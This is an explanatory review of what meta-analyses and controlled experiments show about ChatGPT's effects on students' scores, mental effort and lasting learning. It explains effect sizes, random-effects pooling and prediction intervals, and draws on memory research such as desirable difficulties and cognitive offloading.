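# What meta-analyses and experiments show about ChatGPT, mental effort and learning

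## Performance, learning, mental effort and how effects are measured

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. It answers typed requests in fluent prose, and students soon began using it for essays, programming exercises and revision. In a typical experiment, education researchers have some students study or write with ChatGPT and others do the same work without it, then compare the two groups' scores. Many researchers also ask the students how hard they had to think.

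There are now enough of these experiments for a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies on one question. In *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) pooled experiments from 69 articles published between 2022 and 2024 and found that students with ChatGPT scored higher and reported less mental effort than students without it. In *Can ChatGPT as a generative AI tool enhance university student academic achievement?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a large advantage for university students with ChatGPT.

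Neither finding shows whether the students learned more. Students may score higher because they understand the subject better, or because the chatbot did part of the work they handed in. Less effort might mean that ChatGPT removed a pointless obstacle, such as a badly written textbook explanation, and let students concentrate on the subject. It might also mean that they skipped thinking that would have taught them something. Judging whether the results are good or bad for learning requires separating these cases, which the two averages combine.

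### Performance and learning

Psychologists distinguished performance from learning decades before ChatGPT. *Learning Versus Performance*, a review of that work by Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), defines performance as the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge that are observable during practice or just after it. It defines learning as the relatively permanent changes that support long-term retention (still having the knowledge later) and transfer (being able to use it on something new). For studies of ChatGPT, the definitions also need to include the help available. Performance is then how well someone does a task at the time, with whatever help is available, and learning is a lasting change in what the person knows or can do without help.

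Cramming is a familiar example of how performance can improve without lasting learning. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, describe a student who does well on a test after studying the night before but can't recall or apply the material later. Soderstrom and Bjork call cramming massed practice and describe many experiments in which its early benefits fade. In one, Rohrer and Taylor taught people to find the volumes of four differently shaped solids. One group worked through four problems on one shape before moving to the next, while the other got the shapes in a mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group did better a week later.

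Which study method looks better can depend on when people are tested. Roediger and Karpicke had people read short prose passages and then either reread them or write down what they could remember, with no feedback. Five minutes later, the rereaders recalled more. After two days, and again after a week, the people who had practised recall remembered more, even though they had retrieved only about 70% of the passage and so had reviewed less of the material. Participants had predicted that repeated study would work better after a week, which is a reason to be careful with any study that measures learning by asking students how much they learned.

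Of the older experiments, one by Baker from 1968 is perhaps the closest to the ChatGPT question, because it varied whether people had help. People practised following a target with a joystick, and some had another person physically guide their movements. The guided group did better in training and on the first tests. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched. The experiment shows that help can improve performance at first but lower it later. Physical guidance is very different from a chatbot that can explain its answers, though, and the result doesn't show that every kind of help leads to poor retention.

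Learning can also occur without showing in performance. Tolman and Honzik let rats wander a maze for ten days without any reward, and the animals' routes looked aimless. When food appeared on day eleven, their errors fell almost at once to about the level of rats that had found food there from the start. A study that finds no difference between groups on the last day of term is therefore weak evidence that the groups learned the same amount.

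Mental effort is the mental capacity a person puts into a task, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate it on a scale. It is closely related to cognitive load, the demand that a task and its presentation place on working memory (the limited store that holds what a person is thinking about).

Soderstrom and Bjork's review suggests that effort and learning have no simple relation. Spacing out practice or testing oneself makes studying harder and slower, but often makes the learning last longer. Bjork calls such obstacles "desirable difficulties", but he and Soderstrom add that a difficulty isn't desirable if learners can't overcome it. A student who is stuck on the first line of a proof gains little from staying stuck. Whether a drop in effort is good or bad therefore depends on which effort was removed, and an average effort rating doesn't show this.

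### Assisted, unaided and delayed tests

Suppose one group of students takes a four-week statistics unit with ChatGPT and another takes it with a textbook. Their teacher has several ways to find out which group did better.

She could set a take-home data analysis and let the ChatGPT group keep using ChatGPT. This is an assisted test, in which the group that studied with the AI can still use it. It compares a student plus a tool with a student alone. That is the right comparison for some purposes, since an employer who supplies the tool may care only about the finished analysis. But on its own, an assisted test is nearly useless as a measure of learning, because a student could do very well on it having learned nothing. Essays and programs that students produce with ChatGPT during a study are also assisted tests when researchers grade them as outcomes, even if nobody calls them tests.

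Or the teacher could give everyone an exam without AI, so that ChatGPT can't supply the answers. If the ChatGPT group still scores higher, those students can do more on their own, at least on that day. The advantage may not last, because on Soderstrom and Bjork's definition a test at the end of the last lesson still measures performance rather than learning. A week of cramming with ChatGPT could produce the same kind of temporary lead that the rereaders had after five minutes.

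A teacher's best evidence of learning would come from an unaided test given days, weeks or months after the unit ends, preferably with some problems of a type the students haven't practised. But students can drop out or study the topic again before a delayed test, and a real difference between groups may shrink as both forget. Soderstrom and Bjork advise experimenters to include both short-term and long-term measures, since the effect of a teaching method may depend on when they measure it. Yan and colleagues ask for retention and transfer tests in research on generative AI.

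### Hedges' g

Studies of ChatGPT use different scales, such as essay marks out of 20 or the number of correct answers out of 50. To compare results, researchers divide the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of health care research, uses a version of this measure that social scientists call Hedges' g.

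Take an invented study with 25 students in each group. The ChatGPT group averages 75 points, the comparison group 69, and the standard deviation is 15 in both. The raw standardised difference, d, is

(75 − 69) / 15 = 0.40.

In small samples d comes out slightly too large on average, so Hedges' correction multiplies it by 1 − 3/(4 × df − 1). Here df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of students minus two, or 48. The factor is 1 − 3/191 = 0.984, which gives

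g = 0.984 × 0.40 = 0.39.

The correction hardly matters at this size. With five students per group it would shrink the estimate by about a tenth.

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.39 puts the average student in the ChatGPT group above about 65% of the comparison group. The pooled g of 0.7 that Yan and colleagues quote from Deng and colleagues' review would put that student above about 76%, which is a large effect for any change in teaching.

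One problem with g is that it depends on how much students' marks vary. A six-point gain gives a d of 0.40 in a class with a standard deviation of 15 but 0.60 in a class with a standard deviation of 10, though ChatGPT raised marks by the same amount in both. Cochrane's guidance warns that the method assumes differences in standard deviation come from the measuring scales, not from the people. That assumption is shaky when some studies recruit from a selective university course and others from a mixed school class.

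Another concerns improvement scores. Some researchers compare final marks, and others compare how much each student improved since a pre-test. If marks before and after correlate at 0.7, a standard deviation of 15 in the final marks becomes about 11.6 in the improvements, and the six points turn into a d of 0.52. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, advise against mixing the two kinds of score in a standardised analysis for this reason. (They also mention a check on 21 meta-analyses in osteoarthritis in which the mixing made no detectable difference, so the problem may be smaller in practice than in principle.)

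For test scores, a positive g favours ChatGPT. For mental effort, a g of −0.5 means that the ChatGPT group's average rating was half a standard deviation lower, but the number alone is not enough to judge whether that is an improvement. It is also not enough to identify the kind of test used, since a g of 0.39 could come from an essay that students wrote with ChatGPT open or from an exam a month later.

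### Pooling studies whose true effects differ

One study of 50 students can't establish much. In the invented example, the standard error of g is about 0.28, which is roughly how much the estimate would vary if the researchers reran the study with new students. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.94, so the data are compatible with anything from slight harm to a very large benefit. The obvious way to get a more precise estimate is to pool the results of several studies.

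The pooled result is a weighted average. In the simplest version, the fixed-effect model, the analyst assumes that every study estimates the same true effect and weights each study by 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard error). Larger studies have smaller variances, so they get more weight.

That assumption is hard to believe for studies of ChatGPT. A semester of English writing with a chatbot in one country and a single programming exercise in another are different interventions, and there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect. Most analysts in this position prefer a random-effects model. They assume that the true effects vary from study to study around an average, and they estimate the variance of those effects, tau squared (τ²). Each study's weight is then 1 divided by the sum of its own variance and τ².

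The extra term makes the weights more equal. In a worked example from Cochrane with five trials of hospital rehabilitation, the largest weight falls from 39% of the total under the fixed-effect model to 34% under random effects, while the smallest rises from 9% to 11%. The weights change much more when the true effects vary a great deal. Under fixed effects, a study with 400 students per group (variance about 0.005) counts sixteen times as much as one with 25 per group (about 0.08). Under random effects, if τ is 0.6, so that τ² is 0.36, the weights are 1/0.365 and 1/0.44, and the large study counts only about 1.2 times as much.

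Deeks and colleagues point out that if small studies give systematically different results from large ones, for instance because of publication bias (the tendency for significant positive results to be published more often than null ones), the random-effects average moves towards the small studies and makes the distortion worse. But leaving out a random-effects model can mean ignoring real variation between studies, which makes the summary look more precise than it is. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 31 Cochrane reviews that had not used such a model and found potentially moderate or large variation between studies in 26 of them.

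Heterogeneity is variation in the true effects between studies, beyond what sampling error would produce. Its most direct measure is τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, which is in the same units as g. Published meta-analyses more often lead with I², the percentage of the variation in results that comes from heterogeneity rather than sampling error. One way to compute I² is to divide τ² by the sum of τ² and the sampling variance of a typical study. Deeks and colleagues' chapter gives a rough guide with overlapping bands: up to 40% might not be important, 30% to 60% may be moderate, 50% to 90% may be substantial, and 75% to 100% is considerable.

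I² is easy to misread because it depends on the size of the studies, as *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2016) explains. With 25 students per group and a τ of 0.6, I² is about 82%. With 400 students per group and a τ of 0.1, I² is 67%, although the true effects are spread one-sixth as widely. A high I² means that sampling error can't account for most of the differences between results, while τ measures how much the true effects differ.

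The source of the heterogeneity also matters. Deeks and colleagues distinguish differences in participants, interventions and outcomes from differences in study methods, which make some studies more biased than others. When the heterogeneity comes from methods, a random-effects average is correct only if the biases cancel out, which they think is unlikely. The biases probably don't cancel in the ChatGPT studies if the aim is to estimate learning, because tests taken with ChatGPT favour the group that has it, and no common error favours the other group. It is therefore hard to say what an average over tests taken with and without ChatGPT measures.

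### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A random-effects meta-analysis usually comes with a 95% confidence interval, which expresses uncertainty about the average of the true effects. A teacher who wonders what would happen in one more course needs the prediction interval, within which the true effect of a new, similar study should fall 95% of the time. Readers often mistake the much narrower confidence interval for this range.

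The following values are invented. Seventy studies of about 50 students each have a pooled mean g of 0.70, with a standard error of 0.08 and a τ of 0.6. The confidence interval is

0.70 ± 1.96 × 0.08, or about 0.54 to 0.86.

Every value in it is comfortably positive. The prediction interval has to add the spread of the true effects to the uncertainty about their mean:

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.6² + 0.08²) = 0.70 ± 1.96 × 0.605, or about −0.49 to 1.89.

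Deeks and colleagues' basic formula uses a multiplier from the t-distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of studies. For seventy studies the multiplier is 1.99, which widens the interval only slightly, to −0.51 to 1.91. On these numbers ChatGPT clearly helps on average, but about one similar study in eight would have a true effect below zero.

More studies of the same sort would barely narrow the prediction interval. With 140 of them, the standard error drops to about 0.057 and the confidence interval tightens to between 0.59 and 0.81, but the prediction interval still runs from about −0.48 to 1.88. It stays wide because extra studies make the estimate of the average more precise without making the courses more alike. The prediction interval describes average effects in whole studies, and students within each study also differ from one another, so it doesn't show that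 ChatGPT harms one student in eight.

Gaps like this are common in medicine, where researchers have checked for them. IntHout and colleagues describe a review of seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps. The pooled difference in symptoms was −0.51 standard deviations in favour of the steroids, with a confidence interval from −0.96 to −0.07, which most readers would take as a modest but real benefit. But the prediction interval ran from −1.60 to 0.58, and they estimated a 14.7% probability that the steroids would have no benefit, or would cause harm, in a new study. They then examined 479 Cochrane meta-analyses that had a statistically significant result and some measured heterogeneity. The prediction interval included the possibility of no effect in 72.4% of them, and in all but five of the 206 where I² was above 60%.

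Prediction intervals also have weaknesses. The formula assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve, which is hard to check. With only a handful of studies, the estimate of how much those effects vary (τ) is poor enough to make the interval misleadingly wide or narrow. The interval is also only as good as the studies behind it. If most of them tested people while they were using ChatGPT, it predicts the result of another test taken with ChatGPT.

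Researchers have interpreted the pooled results on ChatGPT in three main ways. Some take the findings of Deng and colleagues more or less at face value and conclude that ChatGPT improves learning and makes it easier. Yan and colleagues think the higher scores probably reflect immediate success at a task, and that the effort students saved may have been effort they needed to make. *Color Me Confounded* argues that lessons with and without ChatGPT tend to differ in so many other ways that nobody can attribute the results to ChatGPT.

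## The case that ChatGPT improves learning and makes it easier

Many experiments support the view that ChatGPT improves learning, as does a theory of why studying could work better when it takes less effort. Surveys can't settle the question because students who use ChatGPT a lot may also be more diligent than their classmates, or further behind, so a link between use and marks is weak evidence of cause. Deng and colleagues therefore reviewed only experimental studies.

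### Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis

Deng and colleagues searched five databases for English-language journal articles and conference papers published between December 2022 and August 2024. *Color Me Confounded* reproduces their criteria. A study had to involve students, with at least one group that used ChatGPT (or an application built on it) and at least one that did not. Both experiments and quasi-experiments qualified, so some researchers compared existing classes instead of assigning students to groups at random. Outcomes could be cognitive, emotional or psychological, so studies of enjoyment counted alongside studies of exam marks. Sixty-nine articles met the criteria, and Deng and colleagues pooled 62 of them.

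A typical study took place in a university course, most often a language course, where students used ChatGPT themselves as part of normal teaching. In *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT's Influence on Learning Achievement* (Doo and Park, 2026), about 84% of the studies involved undergraduates, 87% took place in classrooms and 71% came from Asia. For university teachers, this is a strength of the evidence, because it comes from ordinary courses rather than hour-long laboratory sessions. There was much less evidence on schoolchildren.

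ChatGPT's pooled effect on academic performance was g = 0.712. The effect was 0.754 for undergraduates and 0.547 for school pupils, though this difference was not statistically significant. Students who used ChatGPT also scored higher on affective-motivational states, which include enjoyment and motivation, and on higher-order thinking, meaning their inclination to think critically or solve problems. Their mental effort was lower. Self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed at a task, did not change significantly.

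In these results, students who use ChatGPT do better, like the work more and find it less taxing. The lack of a significant average gain in self-efficacy is somewhat surprising, because students who have learned more should feel more capable. But confidence may lag behind ability, and a non-significant average is weak evidence that nothing changed. The drop in mental effort is also less certain than the rise in scores. Doo and Park, summarising the same review, describe its findings on mental effort and self-efficacy as weaker or inconsistent.

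Deng and colleagues warn that few of the studies began with a power analysis, which calculates how many students a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. Without one, a small study can easily miss a real effect. Deng and colleagues also want longer follow-up, since students may be more motivated simply because ChatGPT is new to them, and objective measures of higher-order thinking alongside students' self-assessments.

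Their most important warning concerns the tests. They ask researchers to separate the quality of what ChatGPT produces from the effect of the teaching on the student, and they suggest three ways to do it: more complex projects in which students have to demonstrate a skill, supervised exams, or marking for originality as well as quality. Only the supervised exam clearly separates the two, because a student can also use ChatGPT on a complex project, and an originality mark would not show who had the original idea. Still, this is a large concession from the researchers who produced the best-known favourable result. They did not think existing tests could show whether students had learned more or ChatGPT had simply produced better work.

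### Later meta-analyses

Other teams have since pooled the experiments with different search dates and inclusion rules. Three counted only studies of ChatGPT: Doo and Park; Liu, Zuo and Lu (2025), in *The Impact of ChatGPT on Students' Academic Achievement*; and Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT's impact on student learning outcomes*. Others accepted studies of any generative AI tool. They include Gu and Yan (2025), in *Effects of GenAI interventions on student academic performance*; Han, Peng and Liu (2025), in *The impact of GenAI on learning outcomes*; and Tang, Wang and colleagues, in the preprint *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?* *A Meta-Review of AI-Powered Chatbots and Their Impact on Learning Outcomes*, presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association, pooled 12 meta-analyses.

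The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Meta-analysis | Date | Studies | Outcome | Pooled effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | April 2025 | 62 across all outcomes | Academic performance | 0.712 |
| Gu and Yan | June 2025 | 19 | Academic performance | 0.683 |
| Han and colleagues | August 2025 | 68 | Learning outcomes | 0.45 (0.43 to 0.47) |
| Liu and colleagues | 2025 | 37 | Academic achievement | 0.577 (0.395 to 0.759) |
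| Doo and Park | February 2026 | 22 | Achievement, including motivation and metacognition | 0.573 (0.451 to 0.696) |
| Wu and colleagues | 2026 | 35 | Cognitive and non-cognitive skills | 0.670 |
| *A Meta-Review of AI-Powered Chatbots and Their Impact on Learning Outcomes* | April 2026 | 12 meta-analyses | Learning outcomes | 0.74 |
| Tang and colleagues | Preprint | 52 | Academic achievement | 1.193 (0.716 to 1.669) |

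All of these meta-analyses found that students with ChatGPT did better on average, and all but one of the average effects lie between 0.45 and 0.74. Yu and colleagues, who looked only at university students, found a larger effect of 0.961, with an interval from 0.706 to 1.216. Whatever the experiments measure, the positive direction of the average does not depend on one team's choice of which studies to include.

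But this agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate confirmations would be, because the teams drew on many of the same experiments. *Color Me Confounded* reports that 31 of the 51 articles in Wang and Fan's meta-analysis, which its journal retracted in April 2026, also appear in Deng and colleagues' review. The meta-review probably has the same problem, since the 12 meta-analyses it combines are likely to share studies. A flaw common to the experiments would affect all of these averages.

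Some of the intervals are also too narrow. Han and colleagues report an interval only 0.04 wide, despite an I² of 95% across 337 effect sizes. Under a random-effects model, those figures are consistent only if a typical effect size came from more than 2,000 students. Under a fixed-effect model, the number is about 110, which is much closer to the size of a classroom experiment. The interval therefore seems to come from a model that ignores the variation between studies, and the estimate of 0.45 is much less certain than it appears.

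Doo and Park's interval is too narrow because they treat 86 effect sizes from 22 publications as 86 independent studies. The publications had about 1,900 participants in total (86.6 each on average), but the sample in the pooled analysis adds up to 6,992 because the same students are counted several times, once for each outcome or comparison. Their finding that true experiments gave a larger average effect (0.762) than quasi-experiments (0.529) is also hard to rely on. They count 18 effect sizes as "true experimental" in that comparison, but elsewhere they describe 18 of the 86 as having no control group and only 10 as true experiments.

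Their prediction interval runs from −0.47 to 1.61, which implies that about one similar study in seven would have a true effect below zero. Tang and colleagues' interval, from −2.27 to 4.64, is so much wider that it would be almost useless to a teacher deciding whether to adopt ChatGPT. Their average of 1.193 is poor evidence that the effect is larger than other teams found.

Gains that came only from novelty should fade over a long course, so lasting gains could support the case that ChatGPT improves learning. According to Doo and Park, Deng and colleagues found larger effects in longer interventions. Liu and colleagues found the largest effects at 5 to 10 weeks, but Han and colleagues found stronger effects in short interventions, and Tang and colleagues found no significant difference by length. These results are too mixed to show whether novelty explains the gains.

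The measured gains from generative AI extend beyond writing to mathematics. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a "living" meta-analysis that its researchers update as new studies appear, found a pooled effect of 0.52 on learning mathematics, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.72. Tang and colleagues did find a much larger effect in language education (1.629), where a chatbot can write the prose that the teacher marks, than in computer science (0.467). The mathematics gains may also reflect help on the test, since a chatbot can solve equations too.

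Two meta-analyses also support the finding on motivation. *Advancing Educational Outcomes with Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, McKaller and colleagues, 2025) pooled 73 studies of AI tools and academic motivation, with 8,342 participants, and found an effect of 0.74. *Generative AI in higher education*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found gains in both intellectual and social-emotional outcomes, though the evidence for the intellectual gains was less stable. Students who enjoy a subject more may study it more, so a gain in motivation could matter even where test scores are hard to interpret.

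Doo and Park compare their effect of about 0.6 with the 0.32 that a 2014 meta-analysis of undergraduates found for intelligent tutoring systems, which are programs designed specifically to teach. They see this as promising. *Color Me Confounded* treats a similar comparison as a reason for caution, because it would be surprising if a general-purpose tool like ChatGPT taught better than software built for teaching. Both reactions are reasonable. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions on almost anything, which older tutoring systems couldn't do, but it can also give students the finished answer, which most tutoring systems wouldn't do.

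### Gains on tests without ChatGPT

Better evidence that ChatGPT improves learning comes from randomised trials in which nobody had AI during the test. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) collects several. In one, researchers at Jinan University in China randomly assigned 125 third-year medical students to review orthopaedics for a week with either ChatGPT-4 or ordinary internet resources. Fifteen withdrew. The ChatGPT group scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on a 214-item exam taken without assistance. With 110 students, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.78, so the gain could be trivial or very large.

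In a second trial, 95 undergraduates who had never studied construction reviewed material on construction engineering. One group had only the lecture slides, another had an AI assistant, and a third had the assistant and a structured framework for writing prompts. On an unaided test, the students with the framework scored 0.86 standard deviations above the slides group, and those with the assistant alone scored 0.09 above it.

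These trials show that students can learn from a chatbot, but not that they usually do, so the safest favourable claim is that ChatGPT can help someone who uses it well. The same collection includes an experiment in which neither unrestricted nor guided access to AI made a difference on an unaided 15-question exam that paid students for doing well. The effects were 0.04 and −0.12, and the students with AI attempted fewer practice questions.

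### Why less effort might help

Higher scores with less effort is what education researchers call high instructional efficiency. In *Comparing the outcomes of the technology‐enhanced learning of sectional anatomy*, for example, researchers asked students to rate their mental effort from 1 to 9 and combined the ratings with test scores. The usual index puts both on a common scale, in standard deviations from the average, and calculates

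efficiency = (performance − effort) / √2.

A group that scores 0.35 above average with effort 0.25 below average has an efficiency index of (0.35 + 0.25) / 1.41, or about 0.42. By this measure, a course that raises scores while lowering effort teaches better. But the index depends on the quality of the test, and if students use a chatbot on the test, the index measures the efficiency of student and chatbot together.

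Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller set out in 1988, offers an explanation of how ChatGPT could both improve learning and make it easier. The theory distinguishes working memory, which is small and holds things only briefly, from long-term memory, which has no practical limit and stores knowledge as schemas, organised patterns that a person can treat as a single item. An experienced programmer looks at a few lines of code and sees "add these numbers up", where a beginner sees twenty separate symbols. Learning means building schemas in working memory and practising them until they become automatic.

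In *Generative AI and cognitive load in education*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the three kinds of load in cognitive load theory. Intrinsic load comes from the material, and depends on how many connected elements the learner has to hold in mind and how much she already knows. Extraneous load comes from how the task is presented and from anything else in it that is irrelevant to learning. Germane load is the effort of building the schema. On this view, good teaching keeps intrinsic load manageable and cuts extraneous load to leave capacity for germane load, rather than minimizing load overall.

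Take a student in her second week of programming, who has to learn what a loop does. Her exercise is to add up the numbers from 1 to 4 in the Python language, and the finished program looks like this:

```
total = 0
for i in range(1, 5):
    total = total + i
print(total)
```

To understand the code, she has to see that the indented line runs four times, that `i` has a new value each time, and that `total` keeps its value from one run to the next. The intrinsic load comes from having to hold these facts in mind at once, because they only make sense together.

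Now suppose she leaves out the colon at the end of the second line, and Python stops with a syntax error. She doesn't know what is wrong, so she searches the web and finds a forum answer about a program that does something different and uses other names. She spends ten minutes comparing the two programs line by line, which teaches her almost nothing about loops. Her working memory is full of both programs and their differences, and by the time she finds the missing colon she has lost track of what `total` was for.

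With ChatGPT, she pastes in the line, asks why it fails, and finds out that it needs a colon. She adds the colon, runs the program, gets 10, and has enough attention left to wonder why. She works through it by hand, finding that `total` is 1 after the first pass, then 3, then 6, then 10. Those few minutes of tracing are the germane load, when she learns what a loop does.

Suppose she has capacity for 10 units of mental load. These numbers are invented, and nobody measures load in such units. The loop itself takes 5 and searching for the colon takes 4, which leaves 1 for tracing. With ChatGPT, finding the colon takes only 1, which leaves 4 for tracing. If she uses 3 of those 4, her total effort falls from 10 to 9, but she does three times as much of the work that builds the schema. She would report less effort and do better on a later test taken without help.

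Doo and Park suggest that learners gained because ChatGPT's immediate explanations cut extraneous load and let them concentrate on germane processing. This is a plausible interpretation, but they didn't test it, as their meta-analysis has no separate result for cognitive load. Qian and colleagues write that ChatGPT can also lower extraneous load by breaking a complex task into steps, writing worked examples on request and putting dense passages into plainer words.

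### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that students use the freed capacity to learn the material. In the invented example, the student might use none of her 4 spare units because the program already runs and her friends are waiting. Her effort then falls to 6, a much bigger drop, and she learns less about loops than she would have without ChatGPT. If she put all 4 units into tracing, her effort would stay at 10 and she would learn the most. So even if the theory is right, the largest drop in effort doesn't come with the most learning, and an average drop in effort can't confirm that the mechanism is at work.

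Whether load is extraneous depends on the purpose of the lesson. Searching for a missing colon distracts from a lesson on loops, but it is part of what a lesson on reading error messages is meant to teach. A student can't always tell which kind of lesson she is in, and ChatGPT will find the colon either way. Removing extraneous load also helps only if the student was short of capacity, so a confident student on an easy exercise would save time but gain little else.

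Yan and colleagues, who are critical of the favourable reading, agree that handing tasks to generative AI can free working memory, but say that lower load doesn't necessarily lead to deeper engagement with the material. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on cognitive load theory to argue that the benefit in programming courses comes from preserving germane processing, the mental effort that goes into learning, and not simply from cutting load.

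A few experiments have checked whether students reinvest the effort they save. Qian and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of cognitive load with generative AI and related educational systems. Sixteen measured extraneous load separately. Seven of these found that it fell with AI, three found no difference, one found that it rose and one found a curved relationship. The other four made no comparison that showed whether it rose or fell. Only five studies compared germane load, and four of them found it was higher with AI. In one experiment, the AI group reported lower extraneous load and higher germane load than the comparison group. In another, where students asked questions at their own pace, AI-generated content had both effects and improved learning performance.

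This pattern supports the favourable reading. But it comes from only five studies, the review did not grade the quality of the research, and students' ratings of their own germane load are a rough measure of whether they were building schemas. Qian and colleagues judged AI straightforwardly beneficial in 16 of the 39 studies. In 21 others, the benefit depended on how much support students had, how much they used AI, what they already knew and how their teachers had designed the task.

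## The case that ChatGPT raises performance at the expense of learning

In a two-page commentary in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, Yan and colleagues object that the title of Deng and colleagues' review calls its outcome learning, when the review reports academic performance. They don't dispute that students produce better work with ChatGPT, or that the work can feel easier.

Deng and colleagues raise much the same concern about measurement themselves. But Yan and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that ChatGPT may get in the way of learning. Lasting knowledge depends on encoding (turning what one reads or works out into a memory), consolidation (strengthening that memory afterwards), retrieval (bringing it back to mind) and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). A student who checks her draft essay against the marking criteria is practising a judgement she will need in the exam.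 If she pastes both into ChatGPT and asks what is missing, she may get a better essay but little of that practice.

Yan and colleagues cite a study in which undergraduates gave classmates better feedback while they had AI assistance. The gain shrank once the assistance was gone, so the assisted results overstated what the students could do alone. But a shrinking gain doesn't establish that the assistance came at the expense of learning, which would require evidence that students ended up worse than if they had never had help. Yan and colleagues also cite Stadler and colleagues on information searches and Fan and colleagues on essays as signs that students think less deeply with ChatGPT.

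Their argument about motivation is weaker. They suggest that students who delegate planning and evaluation lose some sense of control, and with it some interest in the work. Part of the evidence is a comparison of frequent and infrequent chatbot users, who may already have differed. But in the experiments that Deng and colleagues pooled, students with ChatGPT reported more motivation.

### Difficulties that help people remember

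The stronger claim draws on decades of memory research. Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, distinguish a memory's retrieval strength, which is how easily a person can recall it now, from its storage strength, which is how well she has connected it to other things she knows. Someone who has just heard a phone number can repeat it but may forget it by evening, because its retrieval strength is high and its storage strength is low.

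In their theory, the higher the retrieval strength at the moment of study, the less storage strength a person gains from studying. Going over a page again while it is fresh therefore adds little, and some forgetting between sessions makes the next one more useful. This would explain why spacing out practice, testing oneself and interleaving (mixing different kinds of problem) all lower scores during practice and raise them later. In the experiment on the volumes of solids in *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning* (Rohrer and Taylor, 2007), students who had practised mixed problems solved 63% of new problems a week later, compared with 20% for those who had practised one shape at a time.

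Retrieval practice is the closest of these to the ChatGPT question, because a student with a chatbot can always look at an answer instead of trying to remember it. In the second, larger experiment in *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), 180 students worked on a passage of about 260 words over four periods. One group read it in all four. Another read it in three and in the fourth wrote down everything they could remember. The last group read it in one and recalled it in the other three, with no feedback. Half of each group took a final recall test after five minutes and the other half after a week.

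| What students did in the four periods | Times through the passage | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four | 14.2 | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 10.3 | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 3.4 | 71% | 61% |

The students who only read had nevertheless rated their chances of remembering the passage at 4.8 out of 7, against 4.0 for those who recalled it three times. One flaw is that the recall group spent 35 minutes on the passage and the reading group 20, because recall periods lasted ten minutes and reading periods five. But in the first experiment every period lasted seven minutes, and the students who practised recall still remembered more after a week, 56% against 42%.

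Reading a chatbot's explanation several times is much like rereading a passage, and it may produce the same false confidence. Bjork and Bjork had already warned students about looking up answers they could have produced themselves: "you rob yourself of a powerful learning opportunity". According to *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* (2016), producing an answer helps because it exercises the retrieval that the person will need later. The warning covers only answers that the student could have produced, and beginners often ask ChatGPT for answers they couldn't have produced.

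### Easy media and invested effort

Students may also try less hard because ChatGPT seems easy. The psychologist Gavriel Salomon studied this problem with television. In *The Differential Investment of Mental Effort in Learning from Different Sources*, he argued that how people perceive a source largely determines how much effort they put into learning from it. He defined invested mental effort as the number of "nonautomatic elaborations" a person applies to the material, meaning deliberate thinking beyond taking it in, and measured it through self-reports.

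A review of later research, *Television Is Still “Easy” and Print Is Still “Tough”?* (2018), describes Salomon's main experiment, published in 1984. He asked sixth graders how they saw television and print, and how well they thought they could learn from each. A week later, some watched a silent film and others read a textbook story with comparable content. The children were more confident about learning from television, but the readers reported more effort and scored higher on the test. Among the viewers, the more confident children tended to report less effort.

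If ChatGPT resembles television in this respect, a student who finds its answers clear and feels sure she understands them will stop thinking too soon. In a 2012 study cited in the same review, people reported making less effort with a web search engine than with a library system, partly because the search engine seemed easier.

Salomon's results have not held up well, however. Beentjes questioned Dutch sixth graders and found that their confidence depended on the subject. They thought television was better for learning about sport and print was better for mathematics. *Television viewing versus reading* reports a later experiment that contradicted Salomon more directly. Fourth and sixth graders watched the film of one story and read the text of another. They drew more inferences from the films. They remembered both versions equally well straight afterwards, but two to three weeks later they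 remembered the films better.

The researchers also measured effort in two ways. On Salomon's questionnaire, the children reported more effort for reading. The researchers also timed the children's reactions to a second task during the stories, which should be slower when a story takes up more attention. By the second measure, television appeared to take more effort. Most researchers who study ChatGPT and effort also rely on people's own ratings. Salomon's work therefore makes it plausible that students put in less effort when a tool looks easy, but it only weakly supports the idea that lower reported effort means less learning.

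### What people forget when a tool remembers for them

Cognitive offloading means using a tool to do thinking that one would otherwise do oneself, such as writing a shopping list instead of memorising it. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, tested how it affects memory. They had 172 students copy patterns of 12 pictures on a tablet by dragging each picture to its place. The students could see either the original or their copy, never both. Those who switched between them often were using the tablet to store the pattern, while those who studied the original for longer were using their own memory.

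Half of the students had to wait two seconds each time they wanted to see the original. The delay made them rely more on their own memory, and they looked 2.3 times per pattern, against 3.6 for students who could look at once. The students with instant access also finished faster, in 49 seconds against 55, excluding the waiting time. After two other short tasks, everyone unexpectedly had to rebuild the patterns from memory. Those with instant access put 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right place on average, against 7.1 for those who had waited.

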